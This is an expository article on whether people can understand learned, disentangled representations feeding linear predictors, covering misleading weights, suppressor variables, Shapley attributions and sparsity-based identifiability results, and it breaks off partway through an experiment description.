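# How Well People Can Understand Learned Representations That Feed Linear Predictors

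## Background: a learned representation followed by a linear predictor

Many machine-learning models reach a prediction in two stages. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns an input such as a photograph into a short list of numbers. A linear predictor then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list is the representation of the input, and each number in it is a dimension, or latent variable. In symbols, the model is

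x → z = f(x) → w·z + b

where x is the input, f the encoder and z = (z₁, …, zₘ) the representation, while w holds one weight per dimension and b is a constant. Where the output should be a probability, a fixed S-shaped function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the predictor is then a logistic regression. The encoder takes its shape from training data, and in many of these models nobody decides beforehand what a given dimension will stand for.

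Suppose that a fruit packer photographs apples on a conveyor belt and wants to know what price each will fetch. The encoder reduces every photograph to three numbers, which turn out to follow the apple's diameter in centimetres (z₁), the share of its skin that is red (z₂) and the area of bruising in square centimetres (z₃). The predictor is

price in cents = 10·z₁ + 20·z₂ − 6·z₃ − 30.

The predicted price of an apple 8 cm across, half red, with 2 cm² of bruising is 80 + 10 − 12 − 30 = 48 cents. A grower who wonders why the price isn't higher can see that the bruising lowered it by 12 cents.

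Diameter, redness and bruising are factors of variation, meaning properties that differ from one apple to the next and that helped to produce the photograph. A representation is disentangled when each dimension corresponds to one factor. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a learned representation equal to D·P·f\*(x), where f\*(x) is the list of true factors, P is a matrix that reorders the list and D is a matrix that rescales each entry. A representation therefore stays disentangled if the diameter is measured in inches or the bruising is listed first. Any other representation is entangled. For example, an encoder might output u₁ = z₁ + z₃ and u₃ = z₁ − z₃ instead of diameter and bruising. The predictor 2·u₁ + 20·z₂ + 8·u₃ − 30 then gives the same 48 cents for the same apple, but people at the packing shed don't think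 in terms of diameter plus bruised area.

The definition depends on two assumptions. The first is that a true list of factors exists. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) spells out the version used in research on causal representations, which is that hidden factors cause the data through a function that mixes them. Artificial data satisfy this by construction. In dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images used heavily in disentanglement research, a program draws each picture from five settings (shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position). Nobody has such a list for photographs of real apples. The second assumption is that the representation has room for every factor. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features inside a large language model, points out that work on disentanglement generally assumes no more factors than dimensions.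 The methods in that study start from the opposite assumption.

### Why not pixels, and why not experts

A linear model on well-chosen measurements is about as easy to understand as a model can be. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, attribute this to three properties: the inputs are tied to something observed, each weight shows how much and in which direction its input moves the prediction, and the model adds these effects, so each can be examined separately.

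In a linear model on pixels, each weight still has a sign and the contributions still add up, but most of the inputs no longer have a clear meaning to people. A model on a 64-by-64 image has 4,096 weights, and the weight on the pixel in row 30, column 12 doesn't correspond to anything a person looks for in a picture. If the apple in the image moves slightly, that pixel shows something else. People read images in strokes, textures and shapes, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observe, and explanations in terms of single pixels tend to be noisy and to react to changes that no viewer can see. Accuracy also suffers. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in their review *Representation Learning*, consider it hopeless to rely on linear models alone for tasks like vision unless someone first supplies suitable features.

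Experts can design features by hand. Doctors who examine tissue for tumours look at how rugged, irregular or elongated it is, and a programmer can try to turn each of these properties into a measurement. This work is slow, and Bengio and colleagues regard the need for it as a sign of weakness in the learning algorithms. Experts also miss useful features. One might design detectors for spokes and circles to tell a bicycle wheel from a car wheel, but Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, argues that the images contain countless subtler clues that no designer would think to include. Whitney says this is why learned features overtook designed ones wherever data were plentiful.

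The two-stage model is meant to combine features learned by a network with a sum that anyone can follow, but nothing in this design makes the features meaningful. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that without explicit constraints, a network's intermediate values may encode spurious correlations or tangled interactions, and that explanations built on them are then unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask that learned concepts preserve the relevant information, overlap little, and have an immediate meaning for people. They can build the first two conditions into training. To convey what each concept means, they show a few training examples that score highest on it, and they concede that this part is more subjective.

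### The original case for disentangling

Bengio and colleagues argued for disentangled representations because they can be reused across tasks; readability was not the main reason researchers originally gave for wanting them. An image results from light sources, object shapes and surface materials acting together, and a common approach is to build features that do not respond to irrelevant factors. But it is hard to know in advance which factors will be irrelevant, especially when one set of features may have to serve several tasks. For example, a packer who wants a price from a photograph does not need information about the lighting, but an electrician looking for a failing lamp needs little else. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the safest approach is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. They also expected such a representation to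 be more robust.

A year later, Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) said that a representation disentangles the factors if a simple function of it, such as a linear one, can recover them, ideally from only a few of its elements. A new task then becomes easy to learn, because the learner only has to find the elements that matter. Linear predictors were therefore part of the idea from early on, but as a way to help algorithms learn from few examples.

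Bengio and colleagues do mention people at one point in the 2012 review, when discussing one of their general assumptions about the world, that things fall into natural clusters. They remark that this fits the idea that humans have named categories because of such structure in the data. If the same were true of factors in general, an algorithm that found the statistical structure would tend to find the named concepts too. They mention the idea in passing and do not defend it.

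Later work tied disentanglement much more closely to human understanding. Whitney had listed "disentangled", "interpretable" and "reusable" as separate virtues of a representation, closely related but able to diverge. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020) describes disentanglement as the form that interpretability takes in its area. Lachapelle and colleagues' informal definition refers to a one-to-one match with "natural and interpretable factors of variations", and they add that the true representation depends partly on what the practitioner considers interpretable. On that reading, disentangled dimensions are interpretable by definition, so the definition is not evidence that anyone understands them.

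### The claim and its three links

Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, describe how a successful model would help a hospital. The encoder would pick out the features of a chest X-ray that bear on disease, such as the shape of the heart or lungs, and a simple classifier would predict diseases from those features. A doctor would then check whether the reasoning is sensible, and might notice a sign of disease that was not previously known. Hopes like this rest on the claim that a person can understand the prediction because each dimension means one thing and the predictor only adds up their contributions.

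- **The dimensions match factors.** Each zᵢ follows one real property of the input. This is a fact about the encoder and the data, and where the true factors are known, researchers can check it without asking anybody.
- **People grasp the dimensions.** Somebody who sees how zᵢ behaves can tell what it stands for and can judge roughly how high it is for a new input.
- **People understand the sum.** Somebody who knows the dimensions and the weights can say what the model will predict, and why.

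None of these guarantees the next. An encoder could isolate the thickness of the wax on an apple's skin, a real property that affects how light bounces off it, and a grower might look at a hundred examples without working out what the number represented. People can also understand a dimension that doesn't match a single property. A dimension that mixed redness with size would count as entangled, yet a grower might recognise it at once as ripeness. And a person who understands every dimension can still misinterpret their weighted sum, since weights can be misleading even when the inputs are easy to understand.

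Taeb and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their method recovers the true factors, and they call the resulting predictor interpretable in settings where a domain expert can interpret those factors. Where an expert cannot, the predictor is still simple, accurate and built on the true factors. Much of the field has assumed that the true factors are interpretable. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) noted this assumption in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, and they knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with what people understand. The user studies since then, beginning with their own, are the main evidence on the question.

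### Lipton's objection

Well before those studies, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, partly because the word "interpretable" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the weights, could work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with a weight for each of 10,000 English words is more or less decomposable, but it has too many weights for a person to simulate. A linear model with three inputs labelled only A, B and C is easy to simulate but not decomposable, because the labels don't explain what the inputs are.

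Linear models can lose either property. They stop being simulatable when they have very many inputs, and Lipton thought a large one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. They stop being decomposable when their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Losing decomposability is a particular problem because linear models often need engineered inputs to approach the accuracy of a neural network, which can work on raw measurements whose meaning is plain.

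Lipton's example came from a children's intensive care unit. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) tests models that predict 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, taken at irregular intervals over 10,401 stays. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct diagnosis above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ranking diagnoses only by how common they are scores 0.713. Logistic regression scored 0.824 at best on lightly processed hourly values and 0.847 with 1,040 engineered features. A recurrent neural network, which reads the values hour by hour, scored 0.873, so the engineered features closed about half of the gap between logistic regression and the network.

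The heavier processing made the model harder to understand, but how much harder is less clear than Lipton's use of the case suggests. Even the lightly processed version had 936 inputs, so it was already not simulatable. The loss of decomposability was real but gradual. Lipton and colleagues tried to keep their features for missing data simple and intuitive, and some are, such as whether anybody measured the variable at all. Others take more thought, such as a number that peaks when a measurement is missing for exactly half of the hours. The scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show how much of this a clinician could follow.

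The objection applies more strongly to the two-stage model, because its encoder engineers the features using a formula that no person wrote or can read. Keeping z short makes the final sum easy to work through, but decomposability then depends entirely on what the dimensions mean. Disentanglement is the proposed way to give them clear meanings. Simulatability depends on those meanings too. Given a new photograph, a person has to judge the value of each dimension by eye before adding them up, which they can do for a diameter but not for a number whose meaning is unknown.

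Lipton's terms remain in use, though not always with his condition on inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts linear models as decomposable because they give each feature a single weight, whose size and sign show the feature's effect. Experience with users suggests that the condition matters. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with child-welfare screeners who saw a risk score from a linear model with more than 400 features. People had chosen these features by hand and described them in ordinary language, yet the features caused most of the confusion and distrust, more than the model or the type of explanation did. Screeners did not understand why food aid to a family should be relevant to the risk to a child, and they were confused by entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The paper covers tabular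 data, not images or text, so the finding does not apply directly to an encoder for photographs. But a learned dimension comes without even the kind of description these screeners had.

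## How to read a linear predictor, and how its weights mislead

Suppose that somebody has found a good name for every dimension, so that only the weighted sum is left to understand. The prediction for one input is

ŷ = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ.

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the average prediction over all inputs is b + w₁·mean₁ + … + wₘ·meanₘ. Subtracting it from the first line removes b and leaves

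ŷ − average prediction = w₁(z₁ − mean₁) + … + wₘ(zₘ − meanₘ).

Each term on the right is the contribution of one dimension. The contributions add up to the difference exactly, for every input.

A feature's contribution depends on what the input is compared with, so a reader has to know which comparison was used. Suppose the average apple at the packing shed is 7.5 cm across, 60% red and has 1 cm² of bruising. The model from the previous section gives it a price of 75 + 12 − 6 − 30 = 51 cents. The apple priced at 48 cents was 8 cm across, half red and had 2 cm² of bruising. Compared with the average apple, its contributions are +5 for diameter, −2 for redness and −6 for bruising, which add up to −3. Bruising lowers the price by 6 cents here instead of the earlier 12 because the earlier figure compared the apple with an unbruised one.

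In logistic regression, the same arithmetic applies to the log-odds, the sum that the S-shaped function turns into a probability. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If three dimensions, measured in standard deviations from their averages, have weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, an input at +1, +2 and −1 has contributions of +0.8, −1.0 and −0.1. These total −0.3, so the log-odds is 0.3 below its average. The resulting change in probability depends on that average. If the average is 0, the probability falls from 50% to about 43%. If it is −3, the probability falls from 4.7% to 3.6%.

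Percentage points would be more familiar than log-odds, but *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that on the probability scale the share of one input depends on the values of all the others. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, add that some of these shares can sum to less than 0 or more than 1. They also concede that people find it hard to translate a log-odds contribution into a probability, and they consider the choice of scale a practical matter.

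### One set of weights for every input

The weights describe the predictor as a whole, and the contributions describe one prediction. Taeb and colleagues want their hospital to have the weights for the population and the contributions for the individual patient. The dimension with the largest weight may not contribute most to a particular prediction. In the log-odds example, the first dimension has the largest weight, but the second contributes most because this input is further from the average on that dimension.

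Weights are comparable only when the dimensions share a scale. In the apple model, the raw weights are 10 for diameter, 20 for redness and −6 for bruising. Redness has the largest weight because one unit of it covers the whole range from no red skin to all red skin, while one unit of bruising is one square centimetre. If the standard deviations are 0.5 cm for diameter, 0.2 for redness and 2 cm² for bruising, the weights per standard deviation are 5, 4 and −12, so bruising matters most. Contributions don't depend on the units. Measuring diameter in millimetres instead of centimetres cuts its weight from 10 to 1 but leaves its contribution at +5 cents.

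Standardising is essential for a learned dimension because its scale is arbitrary. An encoder may also output redness in reverse, with high values for green apples, which flips the sign of the weight.

### Weights that change with the input

A single weight per dimension can be too rigid. More red skin might raise the price of a Gala and lower that of a Granny Smith, and a linear model trained on both has to settle on one number. The self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoids this by having a second network compute the weights for each input:

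f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x),

where the h's are the dimensions, which they call concepts, and the θ's are the weights. Without further restrictions, they point out, such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to understand. For example, it could set one concept to the constant 1 and leave all the work to its weight.

They therefore add a training penalty equal to the size of ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x), where ∇f(x) is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in the input, and J(x) is the rate at which the concepts change. The penalty is zero when a small change in the input changes the output by the sum of the resulting changes in the concepts, each multiplied by its current weight. The θ's then behave like the weights of a linear model near any given input. The penalty also closes the loophole of the constant concept, because if the concepts didn't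 change with the input, the penalty would be zero only if the output didn't change either.

On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants and the risk scores that a company gave them, the self-explaining network reached 82.0% accuracy and logistic regression 78.5%. Both used the original features, so the gain comes from the flexible weights and not from better concepts. On handwritten digits, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting.

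Because the weights change with the input, nobody can print them once and study them, and whether redness raises the price can be answered only for a given apple. Comparing apples is also harder. The terms still add up to the prediction, but if the redness term is larger for one apple than for another, the apple may be redder or the weight may be different. Nor can a person simulate the model by hand, because that would mean working through the network that computes the weights, which in the experiments was always more complex than the one that computed the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their model interpretable locally but not globally. Local interpretability is enough to explain a decision to the person it affects, but not enough for someone who has to approve the model before anyone uses it.

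### Why independent dimensions keep the reading simple

With fixed weights, wᵢ(zᵢ − meanᵢ) seems the obvious way to divide up a prediction, and the Shapley value provides a theoretical argument for it. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. To apply it to a prediction, we reveal the dimensions of an input one at a time and update our best guess of the model's output after each one. A dimension's Shapley value is the change in that guess when the dimension is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

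Aas and colleagues list four properties of the rule:

- The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- Two dimensions that always change the guess equally get equal shares.
- A dimension that never changes the guess gets nothing.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. For a linear model with independent inputs, Aas and colleagues prove that it equals the contribution, wᵢ(zᵢ − meanᵢ). Revealing zᵢ replaces meanᵢ with zᵢ in the sum and, because the dimensions are independent, doesn't change the expected values of the others. The total therefore changes by wᵢ(zᵢ − meanᵢ) whatever order the dimensions are revealed in, so the average over all orders is the same amount.

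This argument fails when dimensions are correlated, because one dimension then gives information about another. Suppose two standardised dimensions have a correlation of 0.8, both are at +1, and the model's weights are 0 for z₁ and 1 for z₂, so z₁ has no effect on its output. Revealing z₁ first moves the guess from 0 to 0.8, because the expected value of z₂ is now 0.8, and revealing z₂ then moves it to 1. In the other order, z₂ moves the guess from 0 to 1 and z₁ adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are 0.4 for z₁ and 0.6 for z₂, so a dimension with a weight of zero is credited with 40% of the difference.

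Guessing each hidden dimension as if it were unrelated to the revealed ones avoids this. In a linear model, it gives back the plain contributions, here 0 and 1. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends this second version for explaining a model and the first for exploring relationships in the data. In a gene-activity experiment, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that the first version recovered more of the truly relevant inputs from a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest.

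Correlation also makes the weights unreliable. If two dimensions are near copies, the predictions depend almost entirely on the sum of their weights, so the weight pairs (5, 5), (10, 0) and (30, −20) give about the same predictions. The variance of an estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that dimension's variation that the other dimensions can predict. When R² is 0.99, the factor is 100.

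In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features of their chemical composition. They refitted the model on 500 resampled sets of 810 materials, and for many features the weight varied between fits by at least its average size. With twenty times as much data, the weights stabilised and the model explained 73.5% of the variation in this temperature among new materials. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass, which are nearly the same quantity, still had weights of opposite sign. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, removed most of these sign reversals. Sharma and colleagues warn, however, that its weights can change drastically with the strength of the penalty while accuracy barely changes, so accuracy isn't enough to tell which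 set of weights to believe.

A disentangled representation doesn't rule any of this out, because the factors themselves can be correlated, as size and redness are when apples ripen.

### Suppressor variables

A dimension can also have a large weight even though it is unrelated to the thing predicted. For example, a linear model can find the mass of the apples in a crate by subtracting the mass of the empty crate from the mass of the full one, so the empty crate's mass gets a weight of −1. But if workers fill crates without regard to how heavy the empty crates are, an empty crate's mass by itself doesn't help predict the mass of the apples.

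Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the same example for brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

z₁ = signal + noise, z₂ = noise, y = signal.

The best weights are (1, −1), since z₁ − z₂ equals the signal. If the signal and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, a model with z₁ alone explains half of the variation in y, and adding z₂ brings this to 100%. So z₂ improves the prediction even though it is uncorrelated with y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another input.

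A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative input. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel, which carries no information about the class, twice the weight of the first.

Their remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern, which shows how strongly each input reflects the model's output. For a single output the formula is

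aᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ), or in matrix form a = Σw / Var(ŷ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the first example z₁ has variance 2, z₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Multiplying by the weights gives 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for z₁ and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 for z₂. The output equals the signal, whose variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It shows correctly that only z₁ reflects the signal. It would make a poor set of weights, though, because predicting with (1, 0) leaves all the noise in. If the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, weights and pattern are proportional and the distinction disappears.

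Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true map. Penalties that shrink the weights or set many of them to zero raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76, and the patterns reached 0.96 or more. Making a predictor sparse therefore doesn't solve the problem, since a suppressor may be among the few inputs it keeps. Brain researchers now use the conversion widely, with some care. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the size of each pattern entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

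Most newer explanation methods have the same problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what popular methods give on a two-input problem of this kind. Both versions of the Shapley value described above assign importance to the suppressor, as do LIME, which fits a linear model around one example, and permutation importance, which shuffles an input and measures how much accuracy drops. The pattern of Haufe and colleagues gives the suppressor exactly zero, as do a few other methods that account for how the inputs vary together. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply the conversion to linear approximations of a non-linear model, which reduced the importance wrongly assigned to irrelevant inputs in their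 benchmark. The weights of a self-explaining network are also local linear weights, so they can mislead in the same way.

These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a simulation study, acknowledges that the extent of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It could plausibly occur in photographs. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that background areas that show the lighting could act as suppressors.

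Disentangling helps with the first example, where z₁ is entangled because it mixes signal and noise. An encoder that separated the two would output each in its own dimension, and the weights would be (1, 0) because the encoder would, in effect, have already done the subtraction. This works because the target is itself one of the factors, which is often not the case.

### Facts about the model and facts about the world

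Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and has nothing to do with the size of that day's breakfast. Glucose and carbohydrates are both real, separately measurable properties, so a representation that consisted of these two numbers would be perfectly disentangled. With the noise level in the example (a standard deviation of 10), the best logistic regression for diabetes has a weight of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrates. Breakfast is a suppressor here, because it accounts for part of the glucose reading that diabetes would otherwise have to explain.

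The weight of −0.16 means that, in the model, ten more units of carbohydrate lower the predicted log-odds by 1.6 if the glucose reading stays fixed. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are unrelated in this example, so the weight doesn't show that people who eat more have diabetes less often, or that a larger breakfast protects anyone. A larger breakfast wouldn't even improve the patient's predicted risk, because eating ten more units raises the glucose reading by 4, which adds 1.6 to the log-odds and cancels the effect exactly. The weight describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, but in practice changing one input often changes others too.

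*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between dividing up a prediction and finding the effect of an intervention. Doing the first answers the second only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that builds in such assumptions. It gives carbohydrates no importance in the example, but the user has to supply a causal diagram, which is hard to do for learned dimensions because their meaning may itself be in doubt.

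A simpler option is to relate each input to the target separately, in which case suppressors show no relationship to it. Martin and Haufe object that this misses information that only a combination of inputs carries. For example, if y is 1 when two coins match and 0 otherwise, neither coin alone predicts y. The objection has less force here because a linear predictor on the two coins couldn't use that combination either. But looking at inputs separately hides the model's reliance on its suppressors, which matters if the breakfast records are wrong.

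Even without suppressors, a weight can only summarise a curved relationship between an input and the output. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows that the weight is then a weighted average of the curve's slopes, provided that the input's relationship with the other inputs is linear. Otherwise, the weight is a biased estimate of that average.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that experts can't validate a model in a straightforward way from explanations that assign importance to suppressors, because suppressors often don't match what the experts expect. A doctor checking a model's reasoning might see a negative weight on carbohydrates and reject the model, even though it is the best possible one. The pattern entry for carbohydrates is zero, so a display with both the weight and the pattern entry would show her that the model uses carbohydrates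 even though they have no association with the disease. To understand why, she would still need to know how food affects blood sugar.

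## Why the choice of axes matters, and how sparsity can settle it

The two encoders in the first apple example gave the same price of 48 cents, although one output diameter and bruising and the other output their sum and difference. The same thing happens with any reversible linear mixing. If an invertible matrix L turns a representation z into Lz, then

(wL⁻¹)·(Lz) = w·z

for every input, because L⁻¹ cancels L. Two representations are linearly equivalent if such a matrix turns one into the other. Moving between them is like redrawing the axes on a map: every place gets new coordinates, but no place moves.

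Training often fixes a network's representation only up to a linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows this for a large family of models, including many for text, images and audio. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of an ideal encoder that affects the classification is a linear function of the true factors. With fewer dimensions, the best encoder generally distorts the factors non-linearly.

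A network can therefore encode diameter, redness and bruising in full without giving any of them its own dimension. Retraining it doesn't reveal the problem, because two runs can agree closely and both be entangled. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish a representation that comes out the same in every training run from one that matches the true factors.

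### Accuracy does not reveal the axes

Lachapelle and colleagues work out what this means for a fitted predictor. Let f(x) be the true factors and f̂(x) = L·f(x) the learned dimensions. Maximum likelihood picks the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. Call these weights ŵ for the true factors and ŵ′ for the learned dimensions. If both are unique, then

ŵ′·f̂(x) = ŵ·f(x) for every x.

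Any weights w on the true factors give the same predictions as the weights wL⁻¹ on the learned dimensions, and any weights on the learned dimensions can be matched on the true factors in the same way. Both searches therefore cover the same set of predictors, and the best predictor is the same. Its predictions also match on new inputs, for any amount of training data, so test accuracy can't show whether the dimensions are disentangled.

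For example, let s be the size of an apple in a photograph and t its tilt, both standardised, and suppose that the target is y = 2s. An encoder might rotate the axes by 45 degrees and output

a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (s − t)/√2.

The predictor √2·a + √2·b then equals 2s, so it gives the same predictions as before.

| Axes | Weights | Non-zero weights | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
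|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and tilt | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotated by 45° | (√2, √2) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

The explanations do change. Take an apple of average size whose tilt is one standard deviation above average. On the original axes, both contributions are zero. On the rotated axes they are +1 and −1, so a reader would think two properties of this apple affect the prediction and cancel each other out.

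A penalty on the weights can favour one set of axes over the other. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 4 on both sets, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is lower on the original axes. This gap grows with the number of dimensions. If an encoder spread size evenly over 100 dimensions, the sum of absolute weights would be ten times as large as with one dimension for size.

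Rotations and reflections are the only changes of axes that don't affect ridge regression. If an encoder output size at a tenth of its scale, for example, a weight of 2 would have to become 20, and its square would rise from 4 to 400. The Lasso penalty also depends on scale, so a network could reduce it by enlarging its outputs and using tiny weights. Lachapelle and colleagues prevent this by normalising the encoder's outputs.

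A single task can also make the Lasso select the wrong axes, because sparsity favours the true factors only when the task depends on few of them. If the target were √2·s + √2·t, the predictor on the rotated axes would be 2a, which has only one non-zero weight. The Lasso would therefore select these axes, even though a mixes size and tilt.

### How much a sparse task gains

Lachapelle and colleagues make this condition precise in a second result. With unlimited data, the best weights on the learned dimensions are wL⁻¹, where w holds the true weights. When L only reorders and rescales the factors, wL⁻¹ has exactly as many non-zero entries as w. Other choices of L can turn zeros into non-zero entries, as the rotation did in the example.

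Suppose we now allow the predictor only as many non-zero weights as the task needs. This limit reduces the variance of the fit, because a smaller set of predictors offers fewer ways to match the noise in a small sample. It adds no bias when the dimensions are disentangled, since the best predictor is still in the set, but when they are entangled it may exclude the best predictor and so add bias. In the example, a single weight on the original axes still gives y = 2s exactly. The best single-weight predictor on the rotated axes is √2·a, or s + t, which explains only half of the variation in y if size and tilt are uncorrelated.

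Lachapelle and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation with 100 factors, where neighbouring factors had a correlation of 0.9. They computed a label from a subset of the factors, added a little noise, and fitted Lasso and ridge regressions to between 25 and 150 examples. The disentangled representation was the list of factors, and the entangled one was the same list multiplied by a random rotation, which preserves the information and the overall spread of the data.

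When only 5% of the factors mattered, the Lasso on disentangled dimensions explained more than half of the variation in new data after training on 25 examples, while the Lasso on entangled dimensions and ridge regression on either representation explained almost none. The Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on disentangled dimensions but needed 150 on entangled ones, where it was the worst of the four methods when data were scarce. Ridge regression did equally well on both representations, as expected from the algebra. The advantage of the Lasso on disentangled dimensions shrank as the share of relevant factors rose to 80%, and with enough data all four methods performed about equally. In this simulation, disentangling therefore reduced the number of labelled examples needed only when both the task and the predictor were sparse.

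### How many sparse tasks can fix the axes

Lachapelle and colleagues also prove that sparse predictors can produce a disentangled representation, provided that many tasks share the encoder. Bengio and colleagues had suggested that different tasks would need different subsets of the factors. For example, at the packing shed, one buyer might pay for size and lack of bruising and another only for redness, while packing the apples by machine requires their size and tilt.

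The theorem concerns a nested training problem. For each task, the inner part finds the best linear predictor that uses no more dimensions than the task truly needs. The outer part chooses the encoder for which these restricted predictors do best on average. Under five assumptions, every encoder that solves the problem is disentangled.

The proof first shows linear equivalence. The true factors with the true weights would solve the problem perfectly, so any other solution must predict equally well. If the tasks are varied enough, this is possible only if its dimensions are linear mixtures of the factors. Each factor is then a weighted sum of learned dimensions, and because the mixing is invertible, we can pair every factor with a different dimension that has a nonzero weight in its sum. A task that uses three factors therefore needs at least the three dimensions paired with them. If the sum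 for tilt also included the dimension paired with size, a task that used tilt but not size would need an extra dimension and exceed its limit. Each factor must therefore depend only on the dimension paired with it.

Linear equivalence depends on three of the assumptions:

- Different outputs of the linear predictor must imply different probabilities for the labels. This holds for ordinary regression. It fails for a classifier with one score per class, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, unless the model fixes the average score.
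- The factors must vary enough that no exact linear relation ties them together. Size and redness may be strongly correlated, but if redness were always exactly twice the size, no data could separate them.
- The tasks must include as many linearly independent sets of weights as there are factors. If no task depends on tilt, nothing forces the encoder to represent it properly.

The counting argument needs two more assumptions. One is that the weights vary freely among tasks that use the same factors, rather than repeating a few fixed combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three tasks, whose labels are the sums of factors 1 and 2, of 1 and 3, and of 2 and 3. They construct a mixed representation on which every task still needs only two weights. An even simpler mixed representation uses the three sums as its dimensions. Each task then needs only one weight, so the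 limit on sparsity does not exclude this entangled encoder. Any fixed, finite list of possible tasks violates the assumption, so the theorem supposes infinitely many.

The last assumption is that for any two factors, some task uses the first without the second and some task does the reverse. It fails if every buyer who cares about redness also cares about size. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that factors would then stay mixed within groups, but each group would be separate from the rest. If each task's factors are chosen at random, failure quickly becomes unlikely as the number of tasks grows. With six factors, each used by half of the tasks, their formula gives a chance of failure below 10% for 20 tasks and below 1 in 50,000 for 50 tasks. Real tasks are not random, though, and many buyers may well care about the same few factors.

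The theorem requires labels that depend linearly on the factors, but unlike many results of this kind, it does not require the factors to be independent or to determine the whole image. It also requires a limit for each task that matches the true number of relevant factors. Nobody knows that number in practice, and the exact problem is too hard to solve anyway, so Lachapelle and colleagues replace the limit with a Lasso penalty.

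### Tests on artificial and real images

They tested this method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. Each task had 50 images and included each factor with probability one half, with random weights on the included factors. New tasks arrived throughout training. The score was the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average absolute correlation between each true factor and the learned dimension paired with it, under the best pairing. It equals 1 for a disentangled representation.

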